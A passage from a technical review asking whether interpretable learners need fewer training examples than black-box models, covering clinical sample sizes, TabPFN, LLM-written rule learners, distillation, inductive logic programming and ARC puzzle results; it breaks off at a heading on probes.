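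Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare how stable the predictions are. If a hospital drew another 200 patients from the same population and retrained its model, the predicted risk for one patient could change a great deal. They cite a 2023 review in which 73% of clinical models built with logistic regression used fewer patients than recommended. A readable model trained on too few records can therefore also give unreliable predictions. The problem may be worse for flexible methods, since they also cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

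### Current interpretable learners

Interpretable learners have changed since most of these clinical studies. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 real datasets. Nine methods predicted numbers on 137 datasets, and the other seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes on the remaining 79. The team tuned every method for each dataset and limited ordinary decision trees to depth six.

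Explainable boosting machines ranked first on both kinds of problem. They use boosted trees to learn a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes a joint effect for a pair of features, then add up the results. A user can plot each part, even though the same training method also produces unreadable ensembles. Single trees were in the lowest-ranked group for predicting numbers, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' theorem that trees learn additive targets slowly.

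Billa and colleagues also ranked the methods separately on small and large datasets. For predicting numbers, decision trees ranked lower on small datasets than on large ones, while explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did well on small ones. Symbolic regression ranked lower on larger datasets, but this may be because it ran out of time. Its search used the full five minutes allowed for the final training, and each candidate formula takes longer to check on more records.

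For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods performed similarly on small datasets. Logistic regression did well on these, and optimal sparse trees did worse as datasets grew. Overall, greedy trees were slightly more accurate than optimal ones but much larger. Van der Linden and colleagues found something similar when they let CART grow without a depth limit.

These groups do not form learning curves, because the small and large datasets come from different problems. A method could rank higher on the small datasets just because their targets are simpler or noisier. Billa and colleagues also did not test any black-box methods. They cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues in which black boxes were the most accurate on 14 of 20 datasets, though the best additive models were only slightly less accurate.

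Rule learners are still improving. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) introduced FERL, which was 2.6% more accurate on average than the next best rule learner on 30 tables. FERL replaces sharp conditions such as "over 80" with gradual ones. In its larger trees, it finds the best thresholds on many random resamples of the records, centres the condition on their median, and makes the transition wider when the thresholds vary more.

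Suppose five resamples give age thresholds of 78, 80, 80, 81 and 84. The median is 80, and the median distance from it is one year. If FERL sets the half-width to twice that distance, the condition "80 or under" is fully true up to age 78, half true at 80 and false from 82. Thresholds usually vary more in small samples, so the rules would be more gradual when there is less evidence for an exact cut-off. This could reduce estimation error, but the benchmark did not test FERL on samples of increasing size.

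### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained short rule lists, small optimal trees and well-tuned black boxes on growing samples of the same real data. Yan and colleagues' database comes closer in scale, but its learners used default settings, which do not keep trees short enough to read.

A direct test could use a few dozen tables with at least 20,000 records each. Researchers would set aside half of each table for testing and draw training samples of 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000 from the other half. At every size they would train a sparse score, a short rule list, an optimal tree with at most eight leaves, an additive model, a boosted ensemble and a neural network. They would retune each model at every size, as Viering and Loog advise, using only the records in that sample.

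They would also need many repetitions. If the difference in accuracy between two learners varies by about four points from one sample of 200 to the next, ten samples give a standard error of 1.3 points, which is too large to detect a two-point lead reliably. A hundred samples reduce it to 0.4. The researchers could then report how many records each learner needs to reach several levels of error.

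A second run could keep the same features but replace the real outcomes with ones generated by a known short rule, plus some noise. If the rule-list learner needed fewer records than the ensemble on these artificial outcomes but more on the real ones, approximation error would be the likely reason it needed more on the real ones, because it could find an accurate short rule when one existed.

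## Pretrained models and the examples they have already seen

A pretrained tabular model is a neural network that has already trained on many other tables, unlike the learners in the last section. The best known is TabPFN (tabular prior-data fitted network), which *TabPFN* (2022) introduced for tables of up to 1,000 rows. The company Prior Labs now develops it.

TabPFN is a black box. The versions released in 2026 have between 53 million and 220 million parameters. Yet it is often the most accurate method available on small tables, which seriously challenges the idea that interpretable learners need fewer examples.

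### How TabPFN works

The main training tables are synthetic. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a program that makes each one as follows:

1. It picks the number of rows and features at random.
2. It draws a random diagram of variables connected by arrows, with no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first.
3. For each row, it gives random values to the variables that no arrow points to. It then calculates the others in order, each from the variables that point to it, using randomly chosen functions and some noise.
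4. It picks some of the variables as features and one as the label.

The network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. During training, it receives a synthetic table with some labels missing and outputs a probability for each possible value of each missing label. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the true labels, and the process repeats with another table.

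After this training, the parameters stay fixed. The hospital enters its 200 labelled records and a new patient's record, and the network outputs the probability that the new patient will return. TabPFN-3 calculates this probability as a weighted average of the 200 known outcomes. If the patients who returned get 70% of the total weight, the predicted risk is 70%. The prediction's accuracy depends on the weights, which the network computes from all the records using the parameters it learned from synthetic tables.

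### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

To make a prediction, a Bayesian learner averages over every process that could have produced the data, weighting each by its probability given the data. This calculation is too slow to do exactly for a realistic range of processes. TabPFN approximates the result without doing the calculation.

Suppose half of the synthetic tables come from a process in which patients who live alone return with probability 80%, and the other half from one in which they return with probability 20%. In one table, two of the first three such patients returned, and the network has to predict the fourth. The first process produces this particular sequence of outcomes with probability 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032. Four fifths of the tables with this sequence therefore come from the first process, and the fourth patient returns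 in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of them. The known outcomes are identical in all these tables, so the network must give the same prediction for each. Its average loss is lowest if that prediction is 68%, which is also the exact Bayesian answer.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of such a network on real tables into three parts. Context error occurs because even a perfect Bayesian learner would still be uncertain after seeing 200 records. Prior error occurs because real tables differ from the synthetic ones. Amortisation error occurs because the network only approximates the Bayesian answer.

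Amortisation error was measured on synthetic tables simple enough for a slow standard method to get close to the exact answer. The network also came very close, and most of the remaining gap was at table sizes that were rare in its training. But networks that differed only in their random starting points and training tables disagreed on some predictions, and averaging several of them consistently improved accuracy.

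The choice of synthetic tables therefore affects performance on real data. *TabPFN* (2022) compared networks trained on two kinds. The average AUC on real datasets was 0.865 when random neural networks generated the tables and 0.881 when random diagrams of the kind described above did.

### Results on small tables

We can measure what a prior is worth in records. In the earlier example with ten weights, each true weight was 0.1 away from 0.3. A Bayesian regression could start from a prior centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation τ of 0.1. After n records with noise variance σ², the remaining variance of each weight is about

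σ² / (n + σ²/τ²)

Regression without a prior would need σ²/τ² more records to do as well, or about 100 more if the noise variance σ² is 1 and about 400 more if it is 4.

In *When Data Is Scarce*, van Leeuwen and van Erp ask how strong such a prior must be for a simple model to match a pretrained network. They tested models with exactly the right form on artificial data and varied how informative the priors were. The networks were competitive even with models that had strong and accurate priors. To do clearly better than the networks on data like these, a hospital would have to know a lot about both the form of the true relationship and the size of its weights.

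Another test used samples of fewer than 500 records drawn from larger, real datasets. The pretrained networks predicted both numbers and categories more accurately than traditional regression and tree-based methods. Since the samples came from larger datasets, this cannot be because naturally small datasets pose easier or noisier problems.

TabPFN can do well even on sparse targets, where readable models should have their largest advantage. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) reports that TabPFN can beat the lasso, a linear regression with L1 regularisation, on data that meet the lasso's own assumptions. This result is consistent with the theorems about rotation-invariant learners. TabPFN-3, for instance, processes each column separately before combining them, so rotating the data would change its predictions.

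The real datasets in van Leeuwen and van Erp's test came from TabArena, a public benchmark whose maintainers keep its leaderboard up to date. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *TabArena* (2025) and found that pretrained models did best on the smaller datasets, while boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 now beats tuned boosted ensembles in more than 80% of comparisons on TabArena's 51 datasets.

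*Beyond IID* (2026) covers smaller and more varied tables, comparing 11 models, including linear and logistic regression, on 142 datasets with between 100 and a million training records. For datasets with fewer than 500 records, it averages results over 60 splits. Pretrained models led on datasets with up to 10,000 records. They did worse than boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on very large datasets, and on those where the test cases came from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital.

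Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describes a successor that ranks first overall on the same benchmark. With up to 100,000 records, it also matches the best other methods on new groups.

These benchmarks are not fully independent of the developer. Four of *TabArena*'s seven authors also co-wrote the TabPFN-3 report, and some of *Beyond IID*'s authors work at Prior Labs. The code and data are public, though, and van Leeuwen and van Erp's findings support the same conclusion.

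### Where simple models keep up

Logistic regression still matches TabPFN on some medical tables. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) gives AUCs for both on nine small and medium-sized datasets. The AUCs were within 0.01 of each other on six datasets, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on two of those. But on a kidney dataset, TabPFN scored 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688. The linear model had lower error than TabPFN on two of three further datasets with numerical outcomes.

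A hospital would therefore often lose little by using logistic regression, but could occasionally lose a lot. Other studies favour TabPFN more clearly. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.822 with ten features, compared with 0.728 for logistic regression. That study had few patients, and both figures varied by more than 0.05 between test groups.

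A simple model can still outperform a pretrained one if its assumptions closely match the target. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) tested predictions of the whole range of possible outcomes, not just the average. Pretrained models were already competitive when given 50 records. On a few datasets, they did worse than a specialised model that fitted the structure of the outcome, such as one that took only certain values. In most of these cases, the specialised model was ahead only on small samples.

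The opposite problem occurs when the synthetic tables match the target data poorly. Koloski, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *KnowsTFM* that pretrained models may fail to beat carefully designed methods in specialised fields where data are scarce, have many features and differ from the training tables. Both cases support the view that performance depends on how well a model's assumptions fit the target, and TabPFN's happen to fit a very wide range of tables.

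### Which examples should count?

TabPFN needs very few labeled examples from the hospital, but far more examples than any rule-list learner if we include pretraining. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens, the units in which a transformer processes its input.

However, nobody had to collect or label those examples. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues stress that models trained only on synthetic tables predict well "without seeing any real-world data". A program can generate as many tables as the developer has the computing power to process, whereas each of the hospital's labels requires a patient and a month of waiting, so adding the two counts together would give a number with little practical meaning.

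Giordano (2025), in *The biggest empirical Bayes estimator in history*, argues that real data influenced TabPFN indirectly. TabPFN's synthetic tables come from random functions such as decision trees and neural networks, and decades of work on real datasets had shown that such functions describe the world well. In Giordano's view, that work amounted to a slow search for a good prior, which TabPFN uses.

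Prior Labs mentions 26 real datasets that researchers used to develop earlier pretrained models. After *Beyond IID* showed that such models were weak on new groups and on tables with many features, Prior Labs adjusted its synthetic tables to include more of both. Labels from earlier real datasets therefore influenced the prior, although the network never trained on them. This influence also makes success on familiar kinds of benchmark slightly less surprising.

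Readable models benefit from earlier data too. Someone at the hospital decided to record "two or more admissions last year" as a feature, probably because earlier patients had shown that it matters. The finite-class bound gives a rough estimate of the benefit. For a three-rule list over 50 features, the bound was 392 examples. If the hospital had 1,000 features and no idea which 50 to keep, there would be 4,000 possible rules instead of 200, and the bound would rise to 572. The expert's choice of features therefore saves 180 examples, which the usual count leaves out.

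This help mostly cancels out when both learners use the same 50 features. It matters when a study compares a rule list that uses features chosen by an expert with a neural network that starts from raw records, because the study then tests the expert as well as the learner.

Which examples to count depends on the question, as it did with the features learned on photographs. A hospital choosing a method should count only the labels it has to collect. Someone who wants to know whether restricting the hypothesis class saves examples should give both learners the same prior knowledge. TabPFN's success shows that knowledge gained in pretraining can help more than a small hypothesis class. It does not show that black boxes in general need few examples, since a similar network trained from scratch on 200 records would not have that advantage.

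### Rules proposed by a language model

An interpretable learner can also use knowledge from pretraining. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a rule learner in which a language model writes the rules. CLIPPER adapts SLIPPER, a 1999 rule learner that searches for rules by trying combinations of conditions.

1. CLIPPER gives every training example the same importance.
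2. It draws up to 100 examples, favouring the important ones, and puts them in a prompt with the names of the features.
3. The language model writes one rule, as a short piece of code.
4. CLIPPER tests the rule on all the training examples. Let p be the total importance of the positive examples that the rule covers, and q that of the negative ones. If the rule separates the classes well enough, CLIPPER keeps it and gives it a score of about ½ ln(p/q).
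5. It makes the covered positive examples less important and the covered negative ones more important, then returns to the second step.

For example, a rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 gets a score of ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. Positive examples that the rule covers then count half as much relative to examples it does not cover, and negative examples it covers count twice as much. The finished model adds the scores of all the rules that apply to a patient and compares the total with a threshold. It typically has 5 to 14 rules and runs without the language model.

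Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER on increasingly large samples from seven tabular datasets, including the COMPAS data on reoffending. The table shows the average test error when the language model could check how many examples a proposed rule covered.

| Training examples | Language model writes the rules | Search over conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
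| 600 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |

The learning curves cross between 250 and 600 examples. SLIPPER needed 250 examples to reach an error of 23.9%, and CLIPPER needed about 185, by interpolation. With more data, the ordinary search found better rules. Another version, whose prompt also listed the best single condition SLIPPER found for each feature, was more accurate than SLIPPER at all nine sizes tested except 2,000.

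Most of the advantage seems to come from what the language model has already learned about the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names with arbitrary codes, CLIPPER's average error with 250 examples rose by 1.1 points, more than its lead over SLIPPER in the table. (The average for this test included an eighth dataset.) With the names visible, a language model can suggest that earlier offences predict reoffending before the sample provides much evidence.

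In the prior-weighted bound, sensible rules start with a higher weight. Suppose we could fix the language model's preferences before seeing the records, and they gave the correct three-rule list a weight of one in 1,000 instead of one in 16 million. Without noise, the bound would fall from 392 examples to 199.

The gains were larger on text, where background knowledge is more useful. On five sets of messages and reviews, both learners could use rules that test whether certain words appear. With 750 training examples, the error was 16.4% for CLIPPER and 26.0% for SLIPPER. Both used the same kind of tests, so the difference came from how they chose among them.

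These public datasets may have been in the language model's training data. Kumar and colleagues therefore included a text dataset whose labels were published after the model's training ended. With 750 examples, CLIPPER still had the lower error on that dataset, at 6.9% against 8.4%, so memorised answers cannot explain the whole advantage.

A language model's knowledge, like an expert's, also comes from earlier examples. Medical texts report what happened to other patients, so rules written for a hospital with the help of a model trained on those texts can reflect some of that information. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER mainly with other interpretable learners, so their experiments do not show whether it needs fewer labels than TabPFN.

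### Copying a black box

In distillation, a readable "student" model learns to copy the predictions of a black-box "teacher". The student may learn more from the teacher's probabilities than from recorded outcomes, because an outcome is only yes or no.

Suppose 25 patients fall into one leaf of a tree. Their true risks average 30% across the population, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single outcome, coded as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while a single true risk has a variance of only 0.1² = 0.01. The standard error of the leaf's estimated risk is therefore

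- √(0.21/25), or 9.2 percentage points, from the 25 outcomes
- √(0.01/25), or 2 points, from the 25 true risks.

Matching the precision of 25 true risks would take 525 outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues found the same advantage for learners that receive true probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

A real teacher only estimates the risks. If its estimates for this leaf are 5 points too high on average, copying them gives a typical error of √(2² + 5²), or 5.4 points. That is still better than 9.2, but adding more patients would never reduce the error below 5. If the teacher trained from scratch on the same 200 records, it adds its own inductive bias but no new facts about patients. A pretrained teacher adds more, because its prior may be as informative as hundreds of records.

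A teacher can also label cases that have no recorded outcome. This helps greedy trees, which have less data to work with after each split. With 200 records and eight leaves, each leaf has 25 on average. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, estimated how the features were distributed, generated new cases for each branch and had the teacher label them. For a model of diabetes risk, they used 1,000 new cases to choose each split, although they had only 404 real patients in the training set.

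Their trees agreed with the teacher more closely than CART's did on all 12 problems they tested. They were also more consistent from run to run than trees from an older copying method. But a tree can agree closely with its teacher and still be inaccurate. The diabetes model, a random forest, scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and an exact copy would have scored the same.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) directly compared the accuracy of rule sets evolved to match a neural network's predictions with that of rule sets evolved to match the true labels. They evolved both kinds over 200 generations, keeping and recombining the sets that matched best. The network supplied only yes-or-no answers, so the rule sets evolved to match it could not benefit from its probabilities.

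The tests used three medical datasets, each split in three different ways into typical patients and patients with extreme values. The network learned only from typical patients. The rule sets could grow freely in one series of runs, while in another the program also favoured short ones.

| | Free to grow | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of conditions when copying the network | 39 to 197 | 1.5 to 14 |
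| Copying was more accurate on typical patients | 7 of 9 tests | 4 of 9 |
| Copying was more accurate on patients with extreme values | 8 of 9 tests | 4 of 9 |

Copying the network usually helped when the rule sets were too long to read, though mostly by less than three points. It made no consistent difference when they were short. One likely reason is that the network's answers are less noisy than the real outcomes, so copying them keeps a long rule set from fitting the noise, which the limit on length already does for a short one. The short rule sets were about as accurate as the long ones.

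Kodavanti and colleagues also tried copying the network without any real patients. They drew each feature at random from its full range and had the network label the results. Accuracy on typical patients fell in all nine tests, by between 0.7 and 7.5 points. Random values produce combinations that rarely occur in real patients. The network never trained on anything similar, so its labels for them are unreliable, and the students learned to copy those labels.

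A hospital could avoid this problem by using real patients whose outcomes are not yet known, such as people discharged last week. A pretrained model could estimate their risks from the 200 labelled records, and a program could then search for the small tree that best matches those estimates. The tree would still have its own approximation error, however accurate the pretrained model was. Prior Labs already offers distillation of TabPFN-3, but into neural networks and tree ensembles, which run faster than the original but are no easier to read.

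## Learning programs and logical rules from a handful of examples

The rule lists and trees in earlier sections test the features of one patient at a time. Some other learners return short programs or logical rules that capture relations between things, such as who is whose grandparent, or procedures, such as sorting a list. Researchers often train these learners on 20 examples or fewer.

### Grandparents from a family tree

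In inductive logic programming, both the data and the learned hypothesis are logical statements. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes its three inputs: positive examples, negative examples, and background knowledge (facts and rules the learner can use).

*A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) gives a small dataset about a family of nine:

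```
i
└─ a
   ├─ b
   │  ├─ d
   │  └─ e
   └─ c
      ├─ f
      │  └─ h
      └─ g
```

Here a and b are fathers, and i, c and f are mothers. The learner also receives seven pairs of grandparent and grandchild, such as (i, b), and eight other pairs, such as (a, b). If the background knowledge includes the relation "parent", one rule is enough:

```
grandparent(A, B) if parent(A, C) and parent(C, B)
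```

A, B and C can be any people, so the rule also works for families that the learner has never seen.

Popper, a program that Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced, finds such rules by testing small candidates first and using each failure to rule out others. On this dataset, the search could go like this:

1. The first candidate is "A is B's grandparent if A is B's parent". It covers none of the seven positive pairs. Extra conditions can only make a rule cover fewer pairs, so Popper discards every version of this rule with conditions added. The rule also wrongly covers (a, b). Extra rules can only make a program cover more pairs, so Popper discards every program that contains this rule unchanged.
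2. The second candidate is "A is B's grandparent if A has a child". It covers all seven positive pairs but also four negative ones. Popper discards every program that contains this rule unchanged, but keeps the versions with added conditions.
3. One of those versions is "A is B's grandparent if A has a child who is B's parent". It covers all the positive pairs and no negative ones, so Popper returns it.

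Cropper and Morel prove that this process never discards the smallest correct program if every label is right. If someone had recorded (a, d) as a negative pair, Popper would have discarded the true rule, and the 2020 version had no way to handle such errors.

### Useful and irrelevant predicates

Logicians call relations such as "parent" predicates. If the background knowledge contains only "father" and "mother", a learner that cannot define new predicates needs four rules, one for each combination of the two, and has to learn each rule from separate examples. Only one pair, (c, h), is an example of a mother's mother, so without it the learner would have no evidence for that rule. With "parent", all seven pairs support the same rule.

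Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, gives a version of the finite-class bound for this kind of learner. Each rule must follow one of m patterns, such as "P(A, B) if Q(A, C) and R(C, B)", with at most j conditions. With p predicates, there are at most (m·p^(j+1))^n programs of n rules, so the number of examples needed is

(n·ln m + (j + 1)·n·ln p + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For four patterns, two conditions per rule, and ε and δ of 0.05, this gives:

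| Predicates other than "parent" | Without "parent" (four rules) | With "parent" (one rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 724 examples | 232 examples |
| 110 | 1,299 examples | 371 examples |

Supplying the predicate "parent" cuts the bound by about two thirds. Adding 100 irrelevant predicates raises it by 60% to 80%, so a learner with "parent" and 100 irrelevant predicates still has a smaller bound than one with neither.

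Irrelevant predicates have a much larger effect on the search. Even when "parent" is available, they raise the number of possible programs from about 5,300 to 5.5 million. Cropper therefore built a learner that adds each program it learns to its background knowledge but drops predicates it is unlikely to reuse. On more than 10,000 tasks, it did better than versions that kept all learned predicates or none.

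### Why 20 examples can be enough

Cropper and Morel tested Popper on ten list problems, such as finding the last element or checking whether a list is sorted. With 10 positive and 10 negative examples per problem, Popper classified at least 98% of new examples correctly on all ten. With the same examples and hypothesis class, a version that did not use failures to rule out other programs found no solution to six within five minutes. Aleph, an older learner that also returns readable rules, did no better than chance on seven.

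*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) attributes the data efficiency of inductive logic programming to its strong language bias, which favours a short general program over a long list of special cases. But Popper's hypothesis class was large. Cropper and Morel's formula allows about 2 × 10²² programs of up to two rules, with up to five conditions and five variables per rule. The finite-class bound is then 1,087 examples, over 50 times as many as Popper received.

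Part of the explanation is that each example carried a lot of information. The finite-class bound allows for wrong hypotheses that are right 95% of the time, but most wrong list programs are wrong nearly always. The lists contained random numbers from 1 to 100, so a wrong program for the last element would typically return the right number about 1% of the time. If that were true of every wrong program, the expected number that fit n positive examples would be at most

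2 × 10²² × 0.01ⁿ

This falls below 0.05 after 12 examples. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because some wrong programs are nearly right. A rule that guesses a patient's yes-or-no outcome at random is right half the time, so the same calculation gives 79 examples, even without noise. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect to learn a rule for predicting patient outcomes from as few examples as it takes to learn a list program.

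### Comparisons with neural networks and people

Cropper and Dumančić contrast inductive logic programming, which can often learn from a single example, with neural networks, which usually need many. They cite a network that learned to add 10-digit numbers and could manage 20 digits but did badly with 100. That shows poor generalisation to longer inputs, which is a different problem from needing more examples.

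*Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2024) more directly compares logic learners with statistical machine-learning models, on finding a relational pattern in satellite images with one, two, four or eight labels per class. The statistical models improved with more labels but remained less accurate than most of the logic learners. Among the logic learners, the biggest gains came from tolerating noise and reasoning with probabilities. This is good evidence, but only for one task, and its relational target suits a logical language.

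*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) compared several learners with 389 people on 100 list functions. In each of 11 trials, a person saw an input list, typed a guess at the output and then saw the right answer. For 54 of the functions, at least half of the people learned the function within eight trials, meaning they made no later mistakes.

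Two symbolic learners, MPL and Fleet, roughly matched people when they were allowed 500,000 search steps per trial. Two others, Enumerate and Metagol, did no better than the weakest quarter of people, even though they used similar basic operations and would have found the right programs with enough time. Both search exhaustively, and most of the target programs were too long for that.

MPL needed less search because it has operations that rewrite programs. Suppose it sees the list [1, 3, 9, 7] become [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]:

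1. It stores the example as a program that works only for this list.
2. It splits the program into similar steps. The function turns 1 into 1, 1 and then handles the rest of the list, turns 3 into 3, 3 and then handles the rest, and so on.
3. It compares the steps and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. The result is "turn x into x, x, then handle the rest", which works for any list.

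With only 5,000 steps per trial, MPL still learned at least 84% as many functions as before, while Fleet learned far fewer. But MPL's operations suit some targets better than others. It found non-recursive solutions to 97% of the problems that had them, but solved only 34% of those that needed recursion. It never correctly summed or reversed a list, although people found both fairly easy. Rule and colleagues also chose most of the problems to suit techniques that MPL can use.

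The neural learners in this comparison also wrote programs, so the experiment shows the value of a good search but does not compare writing a program with predicting the output directly. RobustFill did about as badly as the exhaustive searches, and Codex, an early language model for code, did about as well as people at the 25th percentile.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, using ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. An ARC puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the change that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new grid.

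Li and colleagues trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model on the same 100,000 synthetic puzzles. One copy wrote a Python program to turn inputs into outputs, an approach they call induction. The other produced the output grid directly, which they call transduction. On 400 new puzzles, with two attempts at each, induction solved 18.8% and transduction 15.3%.

The model that wrote programs and the model that predicted answers directly mostly solved different puzzles. This was not just luck, because models of the same kind solved similar puzzles even when they started from different random weights. Programs did better on counting, precise calculation and combinations of several ideas, while direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

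The solver can also test a program on the example pairs. Li and colleagues therefore used a program if one fit the examples, and the direct prediction otherwise. This combination solved 26.5% of the puzzles. The test was fairly reliable, since only about 9% of the programs that passed it gave a wrong answer for the new grid.

With more training data and other improvements, induction solved 38% of the puzzles, transduction 43% and the combination 56.8%, close to the average person's 60.2%. However, some of the added data was for transduction only, which makes the comparison between induction and transduction less fair. The search budget also mattered. In a version that tried only a few hundred programs per puzzle, induction solved 14% and transduction 32.3%.

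*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, describes the same pattern. The best entries using either approach alone scored around 40%, and all the top entries combined the two.

These results support the view that only the fit between a learner's assumptions and the target matters. When both forms of answer used the same network, training puzzles and handful of examples, neither was better overall, but each did better on the targets that suited it.

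Both models learned each puzzle from a few pairs, but only after training on many other puzzles. Li and colleagues argue that the models' real training data were the 160 solutions people wrote by hand, since a language model generated most of the training puzzles from them. Adding synthetic puzzles kept improving the results after more handwritten solutions had stopped helping, which happened early. The count of 160 leaves out the text and code used to train the language models.

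### Giving a network a symbolic learner's preferences

A neural network can also learn to favor short programs without producing any programs itself. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts with a symbolic learner of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "some number of a's, then the same number of b's". The symbolic learner gives higher prior probability to languages with shorter definitions.

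They drew 25,000 languages from this prior. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings, then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that such a copy would do better on other strings from the same language. After this preparation, the network could learn new formal languages from few examples. It could also learn from ordinary English text, which is usually too complicated for symbolic learners, and it learned some aspects of English syntax better than a standard network did.

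In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that McCoy and Griffiths's network has only a good starting point, not a prior. When they continued training it on a new language, its predictions for unseen strings got worse. McCoy and Griffiths had avoided this by stopping after 6 to 15 passes through the data.

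The original test also looked only at the 25 most common strings in each language, most of which are short. Well and colleagues tested longer strings from the language in the example above:

| Training strings | Score on the 25 most common strings | Network predicts the string's end correctly up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 51 a's |
| 100 | 0.84 | 39 a's |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 38 a's |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 45 a's |

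The symbolic learner found the exact rule from 1,000 strings, and that rule is correct for strings of any length. The network never found the exact rule, even from 100,000 strings. But after training on just 10 strings, none with more than four a's, it correctly predicted the end of strings more than ten times as long. A black-box model can therefore approximate a short rule from very few examples, but the symbolic learner is the better choice for someone who needs the exact rule.

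### Current models on ARC puzzles

General-purpose language models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. All three scored 98.5% on the original benchmark.

The scores alone don't show whether the models write explicit programs on the way to an answer. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, provides more evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes that it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The higher score came with reasoning that outsiders cannot read, though the runs also differed in other ways, such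 as the reasoning effort setting.

Other systems write down what they have worked out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, which scored 100% on the public games. Tycho can use a second component to build a runnable model of a game and test it against what has happened so far. Explicit programs are therefore one way to reach a top score, but apparently not the only one.

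Language models can also propose logical rules. *ALBI* (2026) compares Popper with a learner in which Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests the candidate rules. Both solved all 30 standard tasks. The Gemini learner averaged 1.7 rounds of suggestions and Popper 6.8, but the Gemini learner took about four times as long. It worked without the limits on variables, conditions and rules that people had set for Popper, so Gemini's earlier training seems to have replaced some of that guidance. *ALBI* does not report how many examples each learner needs when examples are scarce.

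### Language, knowledge and readability

We can use the grandparent example to estimate how much the language and the supplied knowledge each contribute. Suppose rules can have up to five conditions and five variables, as in Popper's list experiments, and the learner has 10 predicates but not "parent". The finite-class bound for a four-rule program is then 2,078 examples.

| | Without "parent" | With "parent" |
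|---|---|---|
| Up to five conditions and five variables | 2,078 examples | 590 examples |
| Four fixed patterns | 724 examples | 232 examples |

The stricter language reduces the bound by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9, and the extra predicate reduces it by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5. These comparisons use upper bounds for one invented case, but they suggest that a well-chosen predicate can save as many examples as a much stricter language.

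Both kinds of help depend on knowing something about the target. Cropper and Dumančić point out that a learner without a recursive pattern cannot find a program that returns the last element of a list of any length, so more examples would not help.

Readability itself does not reduce the number of examples needed here. Popper would need exactly the same examples if we renamed "parent" to "r17". Readable names help indirectly, by letting people supply predicates they understand and, as with CLIPPER, by helping a language model generate plausible rules.

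## Readable features inside neural networks

The logic learners in the last section depended on predicates that people supplied. A trained neural network has already learned many features, and researchers have tried to find and name them. This allows a narrower test of whether readable learners need fewer examples, because two classifiers can use the same network while only one is limited to features that people can name.

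### Probes

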